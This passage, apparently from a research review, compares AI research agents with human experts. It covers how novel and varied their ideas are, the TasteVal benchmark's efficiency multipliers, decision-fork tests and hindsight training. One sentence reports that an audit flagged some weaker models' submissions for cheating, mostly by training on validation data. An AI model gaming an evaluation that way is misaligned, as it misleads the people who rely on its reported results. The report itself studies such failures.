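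In all ten successful configurations, the best method was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained models. Ensembling is an old and reliable way to gain a little accuracy. If some of the human records came from single models, part of the agents' lead may be due to using more models. The agents could also keep the best of ten scored solutions, which favours those that scored well by luck, though published records have probably benefited from similar selection.

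Most of the agents' designs were close to human ones. Of their methods, 45.3% had the same coordinate in the design space as a human method, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest human method in a single module. Among the 96.8% of methods that fell inside the design space, 95.3% of the individual choices had already appeared in human work. Agents also repeated designs. A configuration could produce ten solutions, but the median number of distinct coordinates was 3.5.

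MLEvolve was the exception, with only 16.4% of its methods within one module of a human method and 57.2% differing in at least three. Codex ran the same model, GPT-5.5, but at least 68% of its methods were within one module, so the harness can have a large effect on how far an agent departs from human methods. Departing further didn't bring MLEvolve better results, and it had the worst average rank of the six agents. None of the 23 solutions outside the design space reached the top quarter for its task.

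On the weather task, however, the best agent method differed from every human method in at least three modules, and it beat the human record. New choices were also more common in the best methods of the ten successful configurations, at 12% compared with 4.7% overall. Ten methods are too few to be conclusive, but these figures don't suggest that agents succeed only by copying.

The agents made little use of outside knowledge. All except MLEvolve could search the web, but they searched for existing methods for the task in only 2 of their 60 configurations. When the reference papers were available locally, the agents opened 5.4% of them, and they consulted one of the three best entries in only 8 of 36 configurations. Supplying the papers improved the best score in 20 of 36 matched comparisons, worsened it in 15 and made no difference in one. These comparisons are weak evidence about whether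 reading the papers would help, since the agents hardly read them.

Yang and colleagues infer that agents relied mainly on what their models had learned in training. On the transformer series, even the best agent with access to the papers had an error more than a third higher than the record. The record method may have needed more computing power than one old processor could provide, but an experienced researcher that far behind would at least have looked up how it worked.

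### Ideas before and after execution

An agent may fall back on familiar methods when it has to make something work, so its ideas could be more original than its code. Two Stanford studies tested a model's ideas separately from its ability to carry them out.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language processing for one idea each about prompting, which is how to word and sequence requests to a language model. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' averaged 4.84. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

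The researchers' ideas were probably not their best. Most came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed with 56.1% of these judgments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. Nineteen received an expert's idea and 24 received a model's. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work before writing a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

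| Average score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, proposed | Experts' ideas, executed | Model's ideas, proposed | Model's ideas, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more after execution than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. It is less clear whether the model's ideas ended up worse, because the experts' ideas had higher averages after execution, but none of those differences was statistically significant with each idea counted once.

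Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that its method would work, which only reviewers of the finished project could check. One of the model's ideas, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Another, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had impressed reviewers partly because native speakers were supposed to judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the model's ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but when Si and colleagues left them out, the scores of the model's ideas still fell more than those of the experts' ideas. Some of the model's ideas held up well. "Adaptive Contextual Pruning", a method for keeping long answers relevant and concise, scored 5.0 overall after execution, above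 the average for the experts' ideas.

Even the novelty scores of the model's ideas fell by about one point, although nobody had changed the methods. A high novelty rating for a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the method is new. The size of the drop may not generalize, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older than current models and prompting is a small part of AI research.

### How similar agents' ideas are

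Si and colleagues' agent had a more basic limitation, in that it mostly repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it wrote on each topic, all but about 200 were near-duplicates of earlier ones.

Si and colleagues found the duplicates with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists measures how much the texts differ in meaning. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, applied the same kind of measure to 219,655 ideas from 155 research areas. They combined five language models with five ways of generating ideas, from a single prompt to a tournament among agents. For each idea, they supplied five related papers and asked for something novel.

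The agents' ideas were an average distance of 0.322 from the five papers they started from, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because a human paper can cite one of the five in passing and be about something else. The harness also affected the agents' average distance, which ranged from 0.265 for the single prompt to 0.382 for a group of agents that discussed and revised proposals.

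The models' ideas were also more alike than human papers in the same area, with an average distance of 0.554 compared with 0.599. Ideas from different models were only slightly further apart, at 0.570, so changing the model adds little variety. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the ideas from the fifth, GPT-5.4, were the most alike. The human papers nearest to the models' ideas had been cited about as often as the later human work, so the ideas were not obviously in less promising areas, though citations are only a rough guide to an idea's promise.

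Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was not in the five papers, while 90.4% included a method that was new to those papers. This result and Yang and colleagues' finding that nearly all of the agents' choices were old can both be true, because Yang and colleagues compared each design with dozens of human methods, and a method can be missing from five papers and still be decades old. Newer models also tend to stay close to their starting point. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) found that 44% of the experiments these models proposed from a recent paper were obvious follow-ups.

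Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave models roughly the same starting point as human authors. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those studies and each proposed an idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas, including its own, by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

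The models most often proposed connecting separate lines of work. Depending on the model, such proposals made up between 47.1% and 64.2% of its ideas, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Extra reasoning made the imbalance worse in both models tested with it. In Qwen3-8B, a small model, the share rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. Fuller summaries of the earlier studies did not bring the two models tested with them any closer to the human pattern.

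Prompting the models for gaps across several papers may have encouraged bridging, although Chen and colleagues report similar results with other wordings. A bigger problem is that the human ideas came from finished papers. Researchers had months to revise those ideas as results came in, and reviewers had already rejected many of the alternatives, while the models had one attempt.

Chen and colleagues also compared the ideas that two models and the human authors drew from the same earlier studies. The two models' ideas had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to each other, while their similarity to the human idea was 0.72 for one model and 0.78 for the other. A similarity of 0.83 means little by itself. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that for about half of a set of open-ended prompts, even answers with different ideas typically had a similarity above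 0.7, the threshold used in an earlier study of how alike models' answers are. It is more informative that the models' ideas were closer to each other than to the human one, since all three started from the same studies.

Prompting for creativity does not seem to remove the overlap between models' ideas. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but models from different providers still converged on similar solutions and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

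### Recombination and creativity

Even if agents mostly recombine known parts, this would show a lack of creativity only if human methods looked different under the same measure, and Yang and colleagues give no distances between human methods. They also built the design space from the human entries, so every human entry fits it by construction. A fairer test would rebuild the space without each human method in turn and measure that method's distance to earlier ones. If most new human methods changed only one or two modules, the agents' closeness to earlier work would look ordinary.

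Much human research probably also stays close to known designs, since many machine-learning papers keep most of an earlier system and change one part. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with experts and found no invented component in either group's submissions. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that small, local changes are more typical of people than of models. Replacing one part of an existing method was the main move in 9.1% of human ideas and 0.9% of ideas from the two models they examined in detail. Such a replacement has a distance of 1 in Yang and colleagues' measure.

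The number of changed modules is also a poor measure of how much a change matters. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, changes little more than the prompt, yet Si and colleagues count it among the most influential ideas in its field. Replacing four modules with near-equivalents would give a larger distance but might achieve nothing.

Repetition is better evidence of a real limitation, but the human comparison is also incomplete here. Tang and Yang, like Chen and colleagues, compare the output of a few models with papers by thousands of authors. A single researcher may also rely on a few favourite approaches. Si and colleagues asked each expert for only one idea, so nobody knows how soon the experts would have started repeating themselves if asked for 4,000. Comparing a few models with many people may still be fair for a field as a whole,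 because thousands of researchers could end up taking their ideas from the same few models.

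## Designing and interpreting experiments, measured against human experts

In TasteVal, a benchmark Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, experts and models work on the same tasks under the same limits, unlike in the comparisons with published records and papers. A separate agent does the coding for both, so the results depend on how well the experts and models design experiments and interpret the outcomes. The best model did better than the experts, which is probably the best evidence so far that a model's experimental judgement can match an expert's, at least when a program supplies the score.

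### How a run works

The Researcher is the person or model under test. It receives a problem, 40 hours of computing time on one H100 (a graphics processor for data centres) and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. A coding agent, the Coder, carries out the Researcher's experiments one at a time. The Coder is always Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness.

Jaffe and Sherburn kept the two roles separate. The Coder may not explain a result, suggest a next step or fill in missing details, and the Researcher may not write code or look at the Coder's. Two other language models enforce these rules. One rejects experiments whose descriptions are too vague or dictate the code, and the other sends back reports that contain research advice. Rejected experiments use no computing time. If an experiment is taking a long time, the Researcher can ask another model, the Liaison, why. The Liaison can see the Coder's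 recent activity but may not give advice either.

In an example task, the Researcher chooses training data for a small language model. The pool contains about five billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and the Researcher may use 500 million of them. The score is the model's average loss on clean text, with each language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. If every language got an equal share of about 55 million tokens, the model would train on each Zulu page between four and five times. The Researcher has to find out whether that much repetition helps more than using the space for other languages. It also has to decide how strictly to filter out spam and menus, since a stricter filter leaves even less Zulu.

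Each submission gets a validation score and a test score, computed on separate sets of held-out data. The Researcher sees the validation score and can use it to guide further work. Only the test score counts, and it stays hidden from the Researcher, like the results on private cases in a programming contest.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for the eight tasks, at least two per task. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), the experts had worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft Research. The experts directed the same Coder as the models, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell the Coder whether a person or a model wrote a description. The median expert worked for 67 hours. The expert baseline is the best expert attempt on each task, which is a fairly demanding standard because a model's result draws on all of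 its runs, not just the best one.

### Computing time and final scores

The compute multiplier measures how efficiently a Researcher uses computing time. It is the time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert reaches a score of 1 after 40 hours and the model gets there after 20, the multiplier is 2.

The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of time taken. On each task, Jaffe and Sherburn rescale the scores so that a naive solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. A model that ends at 1.5 has a performance multiplier of 1.5.

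The compute multiplier is hard to interpret when a model's performance is far from the experts'. If the model is much worse, the experts pass its final score with their first submission, so the ratio can't distinguish a weak model from a very weak one. If the model is much better, the ratio shows how quickly it caught up with the experts but not how far it surpassed them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0, whichever is closest to it in time. They then convert the result to the experts' scale, using models that can be compared with two neighbouring references. The newest models' multipliers therefore depend partly on a comparison with Opus 5.0, and the conversion adds some uncertainty, which the published intervals include.

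| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
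| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies wholly above 1. The next three could also be somewhat worse than the best experts. The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can be orders of magnitude larger on one task than on another, so a different set of eight tasks could have given Opus 5.5 a noticeably different figure. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's figure.

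Cheating does not explain the lead, since an audit flagged none of the official submissions from the top four models. It did flag some from weaker models, and the most common violation was training on the validation data.

The models were also much cheaper. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's time at $119 an hour. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the submission with the best validation score. The main comparison gives both sides the same computing time rather than the same budget, so it may understate what models can do for a given amount of money.

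### Faster progress in one measure only

The compute multiplier has grown about 85-fold since GPT-4. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a single growth rate fits the data poorly, while two rates fit well, with the change in December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before then (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and has doubled every 3.0 months since (1.7 to 5.0). The typical doubling time for the later period stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they dropped the two newest models, measured every model directly against the experts, or changed other parts of the analysis.

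Final scores show no such acceleration. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) over the whole period. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about tenfold and the performance multiplier roughly tripled. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose another eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose by only about 60%.

The two measures can diverge like this when progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 15 hours and takes another 25 hours to reach 1. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 0.95 has a compute multiplier of 15/40, or about 0.4. If its successor reaches 1 in 40 hours, its compute multiplier is 1. The final score is only 5% higher, but the compute multiplier is more than two and a half times as large. As models approach the flat part of the experts' curve, small gains in score produce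 large gains in the compute multiplier.

This may account for much of the acceleration, though the data are inconclusive. Either way, the savings are real, and they matter to a laboratory short of computing time. But a three-month doubling time does not mean solutions are getting twice as good every three months. Final scores may also have started improving slightly faster, since the test for a change in their trend pointed to the same date, but the result was not statistically significant.

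Part of the improvement comes from persistence. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved the test score of their chosen submission, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often just tuned the settings of their first working solution, much as the evolutionary searches did in their later rounds.

### How the experts handled noise

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

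If identical runs give losses between 3.37 and 3.43, for instance, the expert knows not to build on a drop from 3.41 to 3.38 yet. Repeating runs takes time away from new ideas, but it may keep the expert from using the rest of the budget on a change that does nothing.

The experts also usually tested one change per experiment, whereas Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment. An experiment that tests only one idea is easy to cancel as soon as its training curve looks bad. The experts cancelled an average of 5.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Fable 5.1, which mostly cancelled because of bugs. The experts proposed 49 experiments per run, about twice as many as either model. Small experiments alone are not a sign of skill, though, since GPT-5 proposed 44 and did far worse.

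One likely reason the models came out ahead despite this weakness is that noise did little harm on these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn chose scoring methods for their low noise, and later ran 24 of the experiments nine times each to see how much the scores varied. A score typically differed from its long-run average by about a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next. With so little noise, a Researcher who takes every result at face value will mostly be right, except late in a run, when the remaining improvements are small. The experts' habit would help more where results are noisier or each experiment costs more.

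This observation comes from reading transcripts rather than from a count, and it concerns the strongest experts, so the typical expert may have been less careful.

### Originality

TasteVal also gives some idea of how original the winning solutions were. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings. A "composed" one combines published components in a new way, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component, and an "invented" one has a component that does not exist in the literature.

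None of the 540 submissions counted as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn then checked about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, and found no inventions either. The experts made only about two dozen submissions, of which 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% (probably two submissions) modified.

The more efficient model runs looked more like the experts' work. Runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 consisted mostly of tuned submissions, and runs above 0.5 consisted mostly of composed ones. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, making up at most one in 30 from any earlier model. The models therefore seem to have become better at choosing and combining known techniques, which Jaffe and Sherburn describe as shallow to moderate optimization. The models did not overtake the experts through invention, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further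 gains require new ideas.

The experts' lack of inventions may reflect the tasks more than the experts themselves. Someone with 40 hours on one processor and a clear score has little reason to risk using an untried component. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study in which 936 agents chose their own hypotheses within broad themes. The researchers judged that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of recent human preprints. The two studies define novelty differently, but the contrast suggests that people are more original than agents mainly when they can choose what to work on.

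### Predicting results and thinking for longer

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out does not need to run it. To measure this ability, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks. They gave various models each experiment's description, along with the earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, and asked them to predict its validation score.

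The scaled error is the prediction error divided by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If the scores had been changing by 0.04 on average and a prediction was off by 0.02, the scaled error would be 0.5. Repeating the last score as the prediction gives an average scaled error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. Because of noise, even a perfect forecaster would have a scaled error of at least 0.211.

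The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and this noise floor. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Forecasting has improved slowly while the compute multiplier has risen sharply. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but better forecasts probably explain only part of the recent gains. It would also help to know how well experts predict the same experiments, since closing half the gap could be a poor result or better than any person would manage.

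Thinking for longer between experiments seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also built a harness that required the model to produce 200,000 tokens of thought and text before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. With this harness, Opus 5.0 was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as at its highest normal setting and cost 53% more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no effect.

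The change in behaviour is more interesting than the estimate. With the extra thinking, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the conditions under which it would stop early. It also searched the literature much more widely and cancelled 3.4 experiments per run instead of about 1.3. Good supervisors try to teach these habits. If a harness can produce them by making a model wait, models may sometimes have the judgement they seem to lack but not stop to use it.

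### Whether the division of labour distorts the result

Researchers normally read their own code and logs, and a bug or an odd data file can be the first clue that an idea is wrong. TasteVal's separation of roles could therefore understate a model's ability. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do all the work itself, with the same tasks and budgets. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 (0.38 to 1.80), almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved through the Coder. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often. It was slightly more likely to mistake noise in the validation score for progress, and it cost about half as much.

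So the separation does not seem to hurt models' performance, although the interval for the ratio between the two results, 0.69 to 1.67, allows a moderate effect in either direction. Jaffe and Sherburn did not run the same check with people, whose performance may have been hurt more. All 24 experts questioned the Liaison, with a median of 28 questions per run. Only 69% of model runs included any questions, and the median among those was four. The experts seem to have wanted to see the work for themselves, or at least to know more about it.

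The experts also had more trouble writing acceptable descriptions. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their experiments per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three quarters of those rejections were for leaving out details that a human colleague would often have filled in without asking. The rejections used no computing time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not treat them as clear evidence that the set-up held the experts back. Still, nobody knows how the experts would have done if they had worked on the code directly, and a model's 2.3-times lead over people who must work through a Coder may not hold against people who can work as they normally do.

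### Taking the score away

In all the results so far, the Researcher could see a validation score after every submission. This score comes from the same kind of data as the final test, so it is an almost ideal guide. Researchers at the frontier usually have to build their own measure of progress and may build a bad one.

Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without this guide. The Researcher no longer had the validation data, the validation scores or the scoring function. The instructions mentioned a hidden score but didn't explain how it worked. Two models attempted these versions six times per task.

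| Model | Compute multiplier with the score | Compute multiplier without it | Share retained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

Both models lost about half their efficiency or more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, though both intervals only just include no drop. The two estimates also agree, and it would be surprising if losing the score did no harm.

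Without the supplied measure, the models sensibly built their own evaluation set in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often assembled one from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the test scores poorly. In the language task, for instance, a sample of the unfiltered pool would be full of spam and menus, so a model that did well on it might do badly on clean text. Choosing an evaluation set that resembles the hidden data is part of experimental judgement, but the main benchmark hardly tests it because its tasks come with a good measure.

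The experts always had the score, so the 0.54 compares Opus 5.0 working without it to experts working with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model, which was slightly better than the experts when it had the score, would fall behind them if neither had it. If the experts also lost half their efficiency without the score, Opus 5.0 would still be slightly ahead, at 0.54/0.5, or about 1.1. If they kept 80%, it would be well behind, at about 0.7, and if they kept only a quarter, it would be far ahead, at about 2.2. As long as losing the score does not help the experts, 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with them under equal conditions.

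For this reason, the most informative addition to TasteVal would be a group of experts who work without the score. They might lose less performance than models do, since experienced judgement ought to matter most when feedback is poor. But going by Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, experts who learned their craft from quick, clear scores may also struggle without them.

The variant also kept a hidden score, and the model still knew what kind of solution to submit. On the open research questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave agents, even the form of a good answer was uncertain.

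Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and about nine times as efficient without it. Newer models therefore seem to be improving at this harder version too, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### What the tasks leave out

The tasks resemble real AI research in many ways, but they are easier to check and need far less computing power. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and a single processor is enough for development, while frontier laboratories use thousands at once and run many experiments in parallel. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a list of 16 features that make real work messy. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks against this list and found an average of 7.5 features, about twice the average for METR's own test tasks. However, this is their own rating, and they acknowledge that some of the missing features are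 among the most important in frontier research.

Jaffe and Sherburn also keep the tasks secret. This stops future models from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the problems are fair or whether another group of experts would do better. Because each task had an average of three experts, with large differences between them, a few stronger recruits could have raised the baseline considerably.

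Researchers also normally decide when to stop working on a problem, but a Researcher in TasteVal must use the entire computing budget. The benchmark therefore does not measure whether a model can tell when the work is done or when a problem is not worth the remaining hours.

Above all, every task starts with a problem that somebody else chose, which matters for forecasts based on the results. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks self-improving AI systems are more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, partly because of TasteVal. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that the ability to pick worthwhile problems improves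 as fast as the ability to design experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen is more sceptical and concludes from early results on another benchmark, InnovationEval, that it cannot yet.

Evidence from political science suggests that models' ability to design studies can differ widely from their ability to choose research questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. They found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This result covers one field and doesn't show how fast either ability is improving. Still, it is a reason to measure the choice of questions separately before assuming that it will keep pace with study design.

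## Choosing a direction before the outcome is known

A Researcher in TasteVal can recover from a poor choice by trying something else, so its final score reflects both how well it chooses and how quickly it corrects mistakes. To measure the choice alone, evaluators have to make a model commit before it sees any results. Several recent studies do this, and two of them also asked human experts the same questions. The experts often did badly.

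### Decision forks

A decision fork is a point in a trajectory where two directions were open and later work shows which was better. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collect such forks from work agents have already done. They show a model the trajectory only up to the fork and ask which direction to take. Their benchmark, TASTE-BENCH, has 502 of these questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research.

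One of the research questions concerns a language model with corrupted embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words and fragments of words). Its loss has risen from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent has noticed that the numbers in the embeddings are smaller than in an undamaged model. It can try many ways of scaling them up, or it can retrain the embeddings on text and leave the rest of the model alone. The attempt that retrained them brought the loss down to 7.38, while the one that rescaled them got no lower than 10.15.

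Pan and colleagues locate that fork by comparing an agent's parallel attempts at the same task. They pair a successful attempt with a failed one and have GPT-5.6 Sol read both in full to find where the two diverged. The model must reject the pair if the failure came from a crash, a typo or bad luck rather than from the choice made at that point.

Other forks come from detours within a single attempt, in which the agent takes a direction, runs into a failure and switches to a direction that works. The fork is the step just before it took the direction it later dropped. In one detour, an agent looking for the formula behind a table of data had worked out that Y was 1/X4 plus a remainder that depended on X3. It fitted a straight line to the remainder, which failed, and then found that the remainder was the cosine of X3. Someone used to fitting formulas might have guessed this at the fork, because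 the remainder ran from 0.541 to 1.000, almost exactly the range of the cosine for numbers between 0 and 1.

Most candidate forks make poor questions, so Pan and colleagues filtered them in three steps. First, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed 4,657 forks and kept the 1,809 that met a list of requirements. Four other models then tried to answer each question from the wording of the two options alone. If all four answered correctly, the team dropped the question as trivial, which left 729. Finally, the same four models read the complete record, including the outcomes, and the team kept a question only if all four agreed with its label.

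Two human reviewers checked the labels on a sample of 100 questions, 30 of which the filters had removed. After reading the outcomes, they clearly preferred one direction in 172 of their 200 judgments, and 170 of those matched the label. The reviewers had also chosen a direction before seeing the outcomes. Pan and colleagues do not report how often those first choices were right, so TASTE-BENCH has no expert baseline.

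### Scores at the fork

Every model answers each question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and gets credit only if both answers are right. Random guessing therefore scores 25% (1/2 × 1/2), and always picking the first option scores zero.

The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, averaged over engineering and research. A model that guessed but chose the same direction in both orders would be right about half the time, so the 25% baseline makes this score look better than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same direction in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions and was right on 292 of those, or 65%. GPT-5.5 came within 0.2 points of GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Opus 5 had the highest research score, 64.3%, but scored only 46.7% on engineering.

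To find out what makes a fork hard, Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge how far ahead someone would need to see before the better direction was clearly justified.

| When the deciding evidence appears | Questions | Mean of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is visible before the fork | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Hints before the fork are enough together | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
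| The first observation after the fork | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| After a completed check or more work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The 21.0% in the last row is below the random baseline. Since the strong models rarely changed their answers, they must often have preferred the losing direction in both orders. The way Pan and colleagues collected the forks probably explains part of this. About two thirds of the questions come from detours, where an agent had already chosen the losing direction, and similar models are likely to make the same choice. The filter for trivial questions also removed forks where the better option was easy to spot. The scores therefore describe unusually difficult forks and are weak evidence of how often agents choose badly in ordinary work.

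Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy changed by -0.2 points (95% interval -3.2 to 2.8) between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna's changed by 2.2 points (-1.6 to 6.0). Both models reasoned longest on the questions in the last row. Pan and colleagues suggest that the models had nothing to reason from at those forks because the deciding evidence did not exist yet. That can't be the whole explanation, because extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.6 Sol in the first two rows either.

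### Training a model with hindsight

The hidden outcomes can also serve as training data. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the output of a teacher model. Pan and colleagues used the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, for both, but included the right answer in the teacher's prompt. The teacher generated reasoning towards that answer. The student, given only the question, learned to assign each word of the reasoning the same probability as the teacher did. A shorter round of training then adjusted the student's final choices to match the labels.

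Pan and colleagues split the engineering questions into two halves with no tasks in common, trained a student on each half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, or from 42.7% to 62.4% with each order scored separately. The untrained model had scored below chance on the second measure, so the student may have improved partly by learning that the tempting option tends to lose in this benchmark.

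The students' choices also helped an agent solve software tasks. The agent, which ran the original Qwen model, attempted 41 tasks with notes that described the forks in each task and recommended a direction. No student advised on a task it had trained on. The agent solved 14.6% of the tasks without notes, 33.7% with the students' recommendations, and 39.0% when every recommendation was right.

Besides recommending a direction, however, the notes identified in advance which decisions mattered on that exact task, and Pan and colleagues knew this only because other agents had already attempted it. The notes also included an instruction to run tests before submitting, and Pan and colleagues do not mention giving the same instruction to the agent without notes. Testing the agent with notes that recommended a random direction would show how much of the improvement came from the students' judgement.

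### Experiments that agents choose themselves

At a decision fork, somebody has already reduced the options to two, but in rTaste, the October 2026 study that counted obvious follow-ups, Kanke let agents propose their own. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and their code, then proposed five small experiments per paper. Every model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team, in which two copies drafted experiments, a third criticised them, and a fourth chose and revised the final five.

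For each experiment, the agent named a number to measure, a threshold the number had to pass, and the probability that it would pass. The agent then ranked its five experiments from most to least worthwhile. Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the experiments, including those ranked last, so an agent's coding skill did not affect its results. Each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor. One provider refused one set of requests, which left 415 experiments, and 412 of them produced a result.

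Three models audited the results, and two more helped judge novelty. Together they found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The papers were only weeks old, so "new" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the paper and were not obvious. An idea counted as not obvious if the reviewing models judged that at most two of ten researchers in the area would list it.

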